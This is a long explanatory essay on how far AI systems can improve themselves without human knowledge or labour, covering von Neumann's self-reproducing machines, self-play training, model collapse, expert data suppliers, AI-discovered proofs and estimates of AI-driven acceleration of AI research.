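In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann began studying how a machine could build one more complex than itself. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, as a lathe makes screws, while living things have had descendants more complex than they were. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his conclusion that a machine with fewer than a "minimum number of parts" can build only simpler machines. Above that threshold, machines can build others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". By complexity he meant roughly the ability to do difficult things, and he never put a number on the threshold.

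Von Neumann did not think copying alone was enough. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949 he called it trivial, since even crystals can do it, according to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*. He wanted a machine that could reproduce and also do other work, which could become more complex over the generations. His design has five parts:

- A is a constructor, which can build any machine from a coded description and a supply of parts.
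- B is a copier, which duplicates a description without carrying it out.
- C is a controller, which operates A and B in the right order.
- D is whatever extra machinery the designer wants to add.
- The tape holds a description of A, B, C and D.

To reproduce, C makes B copy the tape and makes A build new machinery from the description on it. C then attaches the copied tape to the new machine and releases it. Because the tape describes only the machinery and B can copy it without interpreting it, the description doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, copying it and building from it, though von Neumann worked out his design before anyone knew DNA's structure.

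If a random error alters the description of D, the offspring will have a different D and pass it on. An error in A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Complexity can therefore build up by mutation and selection. This is consistent with the bound because the later tapes contain information that the original did not, which comes from the random errors and from the environment's effect on which machines survive.

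Von Neumann's design shows that it is logically possible for a machine to build its equal or something more complex, but not that this is easy. He assumed an almost unlimited supply of ready-made parts, which a real self-reproducing factory would have to make. The first full computer implementation, published in 1995, had a body of 6,329 cells and a tape of 145,315 cells, and needed 63 billion steps to copy itself. Almost any mutation destroys such a machine.

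Zhang and colleagues conjecture that language models face a similar threshold and must be able to simulate and evaluate their own workings before they can keep improving without people. They find no evidence that today's models can do this fully. But the conjecture rests on an analogy and a formal model, and people have improved AI for decades without being able to simulate their own brains.

### The bootstrap fallacy

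The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, listed self-improvement among its seven topics. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes the half-century of failure that followed. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a set area, and people had to program whatever the more general ones "learned." AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and 1980s to discover new concepts, came closest to success, but they too stopped making progress. Critics began to call the idea of an endlessly self-improving machine the bootstrap fallacy.

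Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with a program that makes other programs faster and can also work on its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, and after a few more passes it would gain nothing.

Hall did not think these failures proved a general rule. He argued that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. He found the example of science most persuasive, because science keeps advancing even though every scientist has limits, and he thought anyone who could build one human-level machine could build a community of them. But evolution and science both get information from outside. The environment kills badly adapted organisms, and experiments refute bad theories. AM had to judge its discoveries by rules of thumb that Lenat had written in advance.

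AM and Eurisko are too old and simple to be much evidence of what AI can do today, but current systems still do better with an outside check. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models often made their answers worse by revising them without one. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system that rewrites its own code, relies on tests that people designed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that models degrade when they train on their own output with no external signal. The check need not involve human judgement, though, since a proof checker can verify a theorem and the rules of chess determine who has won.

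### Facts that calculation cannot supply

Calculation is not enough when the answer depends on how the world happens to be. Let M be some unknown fact about the world, X everything a program has to go on, and Y what the program produces from X. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. As *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains, more computing can help a program extract the information in X, but it cannot add information about M that X lacks.

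If someone tosses a coin in a closed room, a program outside cannot work out the result, and neither can any successor it writes. Much of what engineers need to know also has to be observed, such as how much copper lies under a hill or which bearing in a pump is wearing out. An AI without outside information could keep proving theorems and speeding up its own code, but it could not learn these facts.

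How much this matters depends on what the AI already contains. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits, and its makers have not worked out everything that follows from them. The mathematics requires new information to come from outside the program, but it need not come from humans, so the AI could also get facts from a drill, a camera or a thermometer. Mahoney estimated that a human brain can learn a billion bits, although its genes supply only ten million. We learn much of the rest from other people, but natural selection produced the ten million bits in our genes without a teacher.

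## How much human-made knowledge does AI still need in order to learn?

Evolution took billions of years to produce that genetic information. AI companies moved faster by starting with what people had already written down, and they still pay people to teach their models more.

### How people teach a model

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text and code. This step draws on human knowledge, since people had already written nearly all of this text for other reasons.

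After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers next train it on demonstrations. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) explains that each demonstration consists of a question, a line of reasoning and an answer, and must come from human experts or a better model. The developer of the best model has no better model to copy, so it must rely on experts. Their new demonstrations belong to the flow, though they join the stock once saved.

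Training also relies on a continuing supply of human ratings. People compare two of the model's answers and choose the one they prefer, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model can then score millions of answers without human help. But as the main model improves, it writes answers unlike any the raters saw, and the reward model's scores become less reliable.

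In the last step, the model practises on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass a test. People don't have to write out the reasoning, but they do have to supply the tasks and a way to grade them. Sometimes this takes new work by experts. *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026), for example, describes how BenchFlow trained a science model on research tasks that physicists had written.

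Developers can also turn the existing stock of human knowledge into tasks. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes 310 tasks based on 100 published papers, each of which asks a model to reproduce a figure without seeing the original. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues automated more of the process by having an AI agent write both the questions and the checks from a collection of documents and a few examples. A small model trained this way beat the other open research agents, including some nearly ten times its size, on nine of ten benchmarks.

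### The price of expert knowledge

Mercor, a San Francisco company, is one of the largest suppliers of expert teaching. It recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write tasks and grade answers. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network had more than five million experts. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November 2026, double its October 2025 valuation.

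*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises a July 2026 report by The Information on Mercor's finances. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models. By June, its revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

These sums pay for the equivalent of far fewer than five million full-time workers. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million in those six months. If they earned $100 an hour on average, which is a guess, they worked 4.1 million hours, about as many as 4,000 full-time employees would work in that time. At $20 an hour, the figure would be about 20,000 employees. It would be about 1,000 at $400 an hour, the rate recruiters were advertising for lawyers in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).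 Split equally among five million people, the money would be $82 each, so most of them must have done very little work.

Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services. But even ten companies of Mercor's size would need only tens of thousands of full-time workers at $100 an hour, a tiny part of the tens of millions of people Cotra guesses AI relies on. The experts could still be hard to replace, because even a few people may know something that no model does.

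Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has a financial interest in this claim, but revenue at his company, Mercor, has grown. This may be because models have learned what is in textbooks and now need what only practitioners know, or because AI companies have more money and want to enter more professions. Mercor is also preparing for other kinds of training. In 2026 it bought Deeptune, which builds copies of office software where AI agents can practise. It expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

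The limited supply of text also gives AI companies a reason to look beyond it. In the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. If training sets kept growing at their past rate, they would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times but leaves out private messages and company records. Existing models would be unaffected by reaching the limit, but developers could no longer improve the next model just by giving it more public text.

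### Learning without human examples

The best-known system to learn without human examples is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. The original AlphaGo had learned from games by strong human players. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, learning from who won. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

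Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while most subjects have neither. Zhao and colleagues used programming as a broader substitute for Go. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, is a language model that sets itself puzzles. It might write a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the output, an input that would produce it, or the program, given the other two.

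The same model gets one reward for solving puzzles and another for setting good ones. If its success rate on a puzzle is s, the reward for setting it is

1 − s when s is between 0 and 1, and 0 when s is exactly 0 or 1.

A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts receives a reward of 0.875, while one that it always or never solves receives nothing. This favours puzzles that are hard for the model but not impossible. After training, two models with 7 billion parameters scored 10.9 and 15.2 points higher on mathematics tests, although they had practised only on code.

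The gains depended on what the model had already learned. Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all pretrained mainly on code, gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. All three had been trained on human text before they generated their first puzzle, so "zero data" refers only to the later training.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) extended self-play to tasks with no single correct answer. A Challenger model writes tasks, a Solver model answers them, and a Judge model scores the answers. If the Judge never changed, the Solver would stop improving once the Judge could no longer detect the differences between its answers. The Judge therefore has to be trained too, which requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

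J-Zero gets these pairs in two ways. It assumes the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver has trained to answer questions. It also assumes an answer is better when the models divide the task into parts, solve each part and combine the results. Neither assumption will always hold, but both seem to hold often enough for the method to work. J-Zero beat earlier self-play methods by an average of 4.2 points on eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods got worse after two.

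In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went further and did without the pretrained model. They started two small networks from random settings: a generator, which writes programs in a very simple language, and a learner, which tries to predict the programs' output. The generator is rewarded when a program's output would change the learner in a direction similar to its recent progress. It isn't rewarded just for making the output hard to predict, because random bytes are hard to predict but teach the learner nothing.

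The learner never trained on real text, pictures or music, yet its predictions of all of them improved steadily with more computing. Its error followed the curve

L = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computing, E is a floor that more computing cannot remove, and A and α are constants. The generator also discovered programs for familiar mathematical sequences. A Fibonacci program appeared by round 512, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average.

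Cowsik and colleagues explain the curve by dividing what a model learns into two parts. Some patterns, such as repetition and nesting, occur in almost any data, and a model can learn them from programs. Other information is specific to one world, such as the vocabulary of English or the capital of France. Self-play supplies only the general patterns, so the curve's floor is higher than it would be for a model that had seen real data. The results cover only models with fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used real text and DNA to choose the training settings. Simpler artificial data, based on human-designed grammar rules, worked better for text and code.

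| System | What it practised | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go against itself | The rules of the game, the learning method |
| Absolute Zero (2025) | Puzzles about code | A pretrained model, Python, the types of puzzle |
| J-Zero (2026) | Tasks with and without checkable answers | A pretrained model, a ready-made reward model, the assumptions about which answers are better |
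| Self-play pretraining (2026) | Predicting the output of programs | The programming language, the reward, real data for choosing settings |

None of these systems has both broad ability and independence from human data. Absolute Zero and J-Zero can do many things because they start with a lot of human text. Self-play pretraining starts with none, but the resulting model is not yet useful for work. *LongZero* (2026) applies self-play to long documents by having the model write both the documents and the questions, but it too trains an existing language model.

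### Why models sometimes get worse on their own output

Suppose a language model writes "heron" once every thousand words on average, and each new generation of the model learns how often to use each word from a sample of a thousand words written by the previous generation. There is a 37% chance that the first sample doesn't include "heron". If it doesn't, no later generation will ever write the word. Over time, other rare words disappear too and the text loses variety, which researchers call model collapse.

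The same thing happens with measurements. If a model estimates the spread of some quantity from n examples, using the standard maximum-likelihood method for a bell curve, and the next model learns from n examples that the first one generates, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of

1 − 1/n

in each generation. With 100 examples, only about 13% of the original variance would remain on average after 200 generations.

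In both cases, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who made the problem widely known in *Nature* in 2024, found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text in every round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then compared replacing the data with adding to it. In a simple linear model, error after n generations is n times the original error if each new set replaces the last. If the new data joins the old, it is

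1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original error, which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the two figures are 10 and 1.55. A company that keeps its archive of human text can therefore avoid the worst of the problem, and the archive would not need living authors.

Loss of variety can also be hard to notice. According to *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026), training a model on its own output exaggerates superficial features of language while complex sentence structures disappear. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a similar problem in self-play, where new tasks may be worded differently but exercise the same reasoning skills. Measuring variety only within each batch also won't reveal that the model is returning to tasks from earlier rounds.

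Developers can also filter a model's output before training on it. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. If it trains on all its answers, about 80% of its training examples will be wrong. If it makes ten attempts and keeps only those that pass a test, it has an 89% chance of getting at least one correct answer. The test adds information that the model's output lacked, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero.

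*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a study that found self-play needs both control over which data enters training and a reward tied to something real. When either failed, self-play usually collapsed.

### Experience instead of examples

In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for using this kind of learning much more broadly. They thought that AI was close to the limit of what it could learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and science, and that imitating people could not lead to new discoveries. They proposed that AI agents learn instead from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards based on measurable results, such as a student's exam marks, rather than a rater's opinion of a lesson plan.

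"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, to support its claim that experience can far outgrow the human data that comes first. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But proofs, like games of Go, are quick to check. AlphaGo Zero finished millions of games in three days, while a farmer testing a new crop may have to wait a year for one harvest.

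Silver left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a new London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company had raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it chose Google Cloud in June to provide its computers. These announcements show that investors take the approach seriously, but the announcements contain no experimental results.

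Sutton has founded a company too, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator and an agent has to keep updating what it knows. Self-play pretraining seems to be a counterexample, but only for learning general patterns. Cowsik and colleagues agree with Sutton that facts about the world have to come from the world.

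IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that Induction Labs let a model choose what to try in a computer terminal and trained it on the results, using no human-supervised data at that stage. The model did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test it had not seen in training. This is a modest step towards what Silver and Sutton have in mind, because a terminal responds in a fraction of a second and people built everything inside it.

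### Proofs that nobody had taught

Mathematics is a good test of whether a model can go beyond its teachers, because a model cannot have copied a proof that nobody had found. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The hypothesis was that the hardest cases of a problem called 3-SAT take exponential time (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). In 3-SAT, each of n variables is either true or false, and the task is to find out whether any combination of values meets a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps.

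Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. It also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million output tokens. At the ten tokens a second assumed earlier for a human worker, that is about ten weeks of full-time thought. Anthropic's researchers then helped improve the presentation, and the proof has a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

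People were more involved in other results. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. Anthropic says the model's first 650 ideas all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which found a new lower bound but did not settle the hypothesis. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The copies checked one another's work and downloaded 54 papers to see whether the result was new, and two Anthropic mathematicians then examined it. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts several results, including a proof of the hypothesis itself that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released in November.

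The models still relied heavily on the stock. People had posed both problems, and the paper on 3-SAT cites 92 earlier works, on subjects from algorithms to the octonions, an unusual number system. The words "no human input" describe only the search for the algorithm, so experts may have written some of the problems on which the model trained. But once the model had been trained, it needed nothing more from the flow. If everyone had died on 15 October and the computers had kept running, the model could still have found the algorithm and Lean could still have checked a formal proof.

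### When no program can check the answer

Most jobs have no automatic checker like Lean. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 29 public benchmarks for AI agents and finds that they cover only 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a catalogue of American occupations, or about 5%. The true share is higher because companies also have private tests, and a task without a benchmark may still be easy to check. But an expert's opinion is still the usual test for much professional work.

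R-Zero, one of the methods that J-Zero beat, does without the expert by asking a model the same question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. If the model gives the same answer 60% of the time, that answer will nearly always be the most common one, and training will make the model give it more often, whether it is right or wrong. The method therefore helps a model use what it mostly knows already, but it cannot correct a mistake the model usually makes.

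A stricter version requires agreement between different methods. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about tables of data and writes new operations when it lacks one it needs. It keeps a new operation only if a second, independently written version gives the same results and those results obey a conservation law, a rule that certain quantities must balance. In tests, this procedure rejected all 138 faulty operations. It worked without an answer key, but few subjects have totals that must balance. In law, for example, two independent programs could both accept an argument that would lose in court.

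Using another model as the judge does not remove the problem, because the judge's competence limits what a model can learn from it. J-Zero raised that limit over ten rounds, but it started with a reward model somebody else had trained. Nobody has yet shown how far such a judge could improve before its standards drifted from what people consider good.

How much this matters depends on what the AI is for. If the goal is to please a client, the right answer depends partly on people's opinions, which the AI can't learn through practice alone. It would have to keep asking people, because tastes and laws change. An economy without people would have no clients to please and no use for most of what Mercor's lawyers teach. It would need to know whether a chip works or a bridge holds, which it could test. But physical tests take time and equipment, and some of the knowledge and skill needed to run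 factories and handle objects exists only in people.

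## Can AI do AI research without people?

AI research needs very little of that physical skill. Researchers run their experiments on computers and get most of the results as numbers, so a capable enough AI could do every step inside a data centre. Of the three things people supply, AI is therefore likely to take over research first, and the leading laboratories already use their own models for much of it.

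### What AI does in the laboratories now

In a text that 53AI republished, Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing infrastructure and supervise training runs. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

AI has advanced furthest in engineering. It writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and can run long experiments unaided. Anthropic cites a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce research results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly every time fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could complete tasks at least 16 hours long, close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

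It is harder to test whether a model can choose good questions. Anthropic scores its models on how well they could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, only 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. But people were still leading the research in November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the work by mid-2027.

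Results are easy to judge when a single number is enough. Laboratories track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and a program can calculate it without human help. But loss can be misleading, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained in December 2026 (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902. Yet o3 scored higher on an index that combines many benchmarks, 149 against 137, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The difference came from reinforcement learning, the stage of practice after pretraining. An AI that judged its experiments by loss alone would have chosen the weaker model. It would also need broader tests, and people have written most of those so far.

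People still decide which models to train. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan wrote that laboratories must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Part of the human role therefore exists because companies choose to keep it, and a less cautious company could hand that work to its models before they were good at it.

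### More code and faster research

A laboratory that produces ten times as much code does not make discoveries ten times as fast. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes that half instantaneous, Amdahl's law limits them to twice as many projects. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that they would then need only twice as much code. If code output rises much further, either AI has sped up other steps too or much of the extra code is worth little. Another commenter described the second possibility, in which people test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

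METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore looked at how fast the models were improving. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main result, that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

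The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. The estimate also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

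Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI progress is now twice as fast, AI must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. A model's abilities depend on its algorithms and its training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and the growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) give a similar answer. That paper has training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, and training algorithms and improvements after pretraining contributing threefold each. On a logarithmic scale, these two software gains account for 59% of the growth, so software would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate.

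Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold acceleration in algorithms, which would take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

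Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which seems to agree with Cotra's figure. But METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and METR's own research has found that people answer such questions poorly. A tenfold gain also would not prove that the company has passed crossover, because it measures what people do with AI's help, not how much AI could do alone.

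Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a different explanation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But a company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

A 2.7-fold acceleration would require 6.1 times as much labour if only labour increased, or 2.7 times as much of both labour and compute if they rose together. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If so, much of Anthropic's recent progress depended on a growing supply of chips that people had to make.

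OpenAI seems to be speeding up too, but its data are hard to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the previous four years. The models' scores on the capability index have not accelerated nearly as much, so research at OpenAI is probably not going seven times as fast.

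### The software feedback loop

If AI did all the research and nobody added any chips, the AI workforce could still grow, because more copies of a more efficient model can run on the same hardware. Those extra copies would find further improvements, which would allow still more copies. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls this the software feedback loop. Diminishing returns work against it, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

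The outcome depends on a number called r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cumulative effort means all the research that anyone has ever done on the problem. If A is efficiency and E is cumulative effort, both set to 1 at the start, then

A = E^r.

Each doubling of E multiplies the AI workforce by 2^r, but the next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1 − r), times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

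The table covers three generations of AI, each of which doubles cumulative research effort. It assumes that the first generation takes 12 months and that each improved model starts work only when its generation is complete.

| Generation | Work to do | AI workforce if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 0.7 | AI workforce if r = 1.3 | Months if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.62 | 14.8 | 2.46 | 9.7 |
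| 3 | 4 | 2.64 | 18.2 | 6.06 | 7.9 |

Efficiency rises 4.3-fold in 45 months if r is 0.7, and almost 15-fold in 30 months if r is 1.3. By the eighth generation, the faster workforce would need less than three months for its research. Training a new leading model takes about three months, according to Davidson and colleagues, so training would then become the main delay unless AI found a way to shorten it.

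Current estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Epoch AI's estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 for several areas of AI. Davidson and colleagues thought there was about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress.

One reason for the uncertainty is that researchers made their past discoveries while the supply of chips was growing, and some algorithms help much more in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, with 10^15 operations of training and 28 times as efficient with 10^17. By extrapolation, it was 91 times as efficient at the scale of its 2017 debut. If compute had stayed at the lowest of these levels, the transformer would have helped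 far less.

Davidson (2026) uses a made-up example to show how to correct for this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. But if the company had used the new algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

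Davidson considers this correction small. It is small compared with the range of estimates, but it reduces the logarithmic growth rate by about a quarter. It would lower an uncorrected r of 1.2 to 0.91, changing the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Companies could determine the size of the correction by training their new algorithms at last year's scale and publishing the results, as Davidson asks.

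The uncorrected growth rate is also in doubt. The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16- to 60-fold annual fall for 2023 to 2025. If research effort grew as previously assumed, that would multiply r by 2.5 to 3.7. However, MIRI's figure includes post-training and measures the fall in compute needed to match capabilities that other models have already reached, which may be easier than advancing the frontier. A November 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page argues that the data behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise and that experiments are needed.

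### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The calculation of three generations counts only the researchers, but they also need compute for experiments. The substitution formula used earlier for machine and human work shows how much this could matter. Let L be research labour and C the compute available for experiments, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. Research output is then

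Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C).

If labour and compute both start at one unit, ten times as much labour raises output only 1.8-fold, and even unlimited labour would only double it. The software loop would then stop accelerating even if r were well above 1, because the extra AI researchers would be waiting for experiments to finish. With an elasticity of 1, as in Cotra's calculation, ten times as much labour raises output 3.2-fold, and output has no ceiling.

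In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted all research compute alike, the elasticity was well above 1, so labour could easily replace compute. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models the compute could run, it was close to zero, so extra labour would be almost useless. Data from four companies is not enough to choose between these versions. Greenblatt's model and Cotra's calculation assume an elasticity of 1, so the later debate about METR's report has not settled the matter either.

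The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict how well an algorithm will work at large scale. A small test would have shown the transformer's advantage. It was already six times as efficient as its rival at 10^15 operations, which an H100 chip performs in about three seconds at 30% of its top speed. But Davidson also imagines an algorithm that a researcher with few chips might discard, because it is only 1.1 times as efficient in a small run, though four times as efficient in a large one.

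Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Barnett concluded that a cap on compute alone was unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute requirements of the innovations that used substantial resources were doubling every year, which suggests that discoveries that need little compute may be running out.

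Defenders of the software loop reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, stop bad runs early, catch a bug before it wastes a week of computing, and learn more from each result. Yudkowsky assumed something similar in his thought experiment about researchers who think a thousand times as fast. In the formula, this multiplies C by q, the usefulness of each unit of compute. If q rises to 5, the ceiling rises from 2 to 10. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so q could keep rising as AI improves. It will rise more slowly if the important effects appear only in the largest models, because even better researchers can't observe those effects in small experiments.

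Chinese companies have had to do research with fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek managed this with better algorithms, but Epoch AI points out that the most important of them work best at large scale. The 2.8 million hours also cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

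The effects of a more severe shortage may soon become visible. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for many of these arrangements. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

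If a doubled gap means half the research output, Greenblatt's exponents imply that Moonshot would lose 79% of its compute, and the formula with an elasticity of 0.5 implies a loss of two-thirds. Either loss is possible, and a company's release schedule also depends on the chips it needs to train models and serve customers. Still, Moonshot would have the same staff and could use AI in its research, and it apparently does not expect them to make up for the missing chips.

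### Compute for training and compute for research

Kaplan's post helps explain how compute can be scarce even though training runs are smaller than outsiders thought. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This total includes reinforcement learning, according to a thread in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another participant in the thread noted that the largest Claude models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

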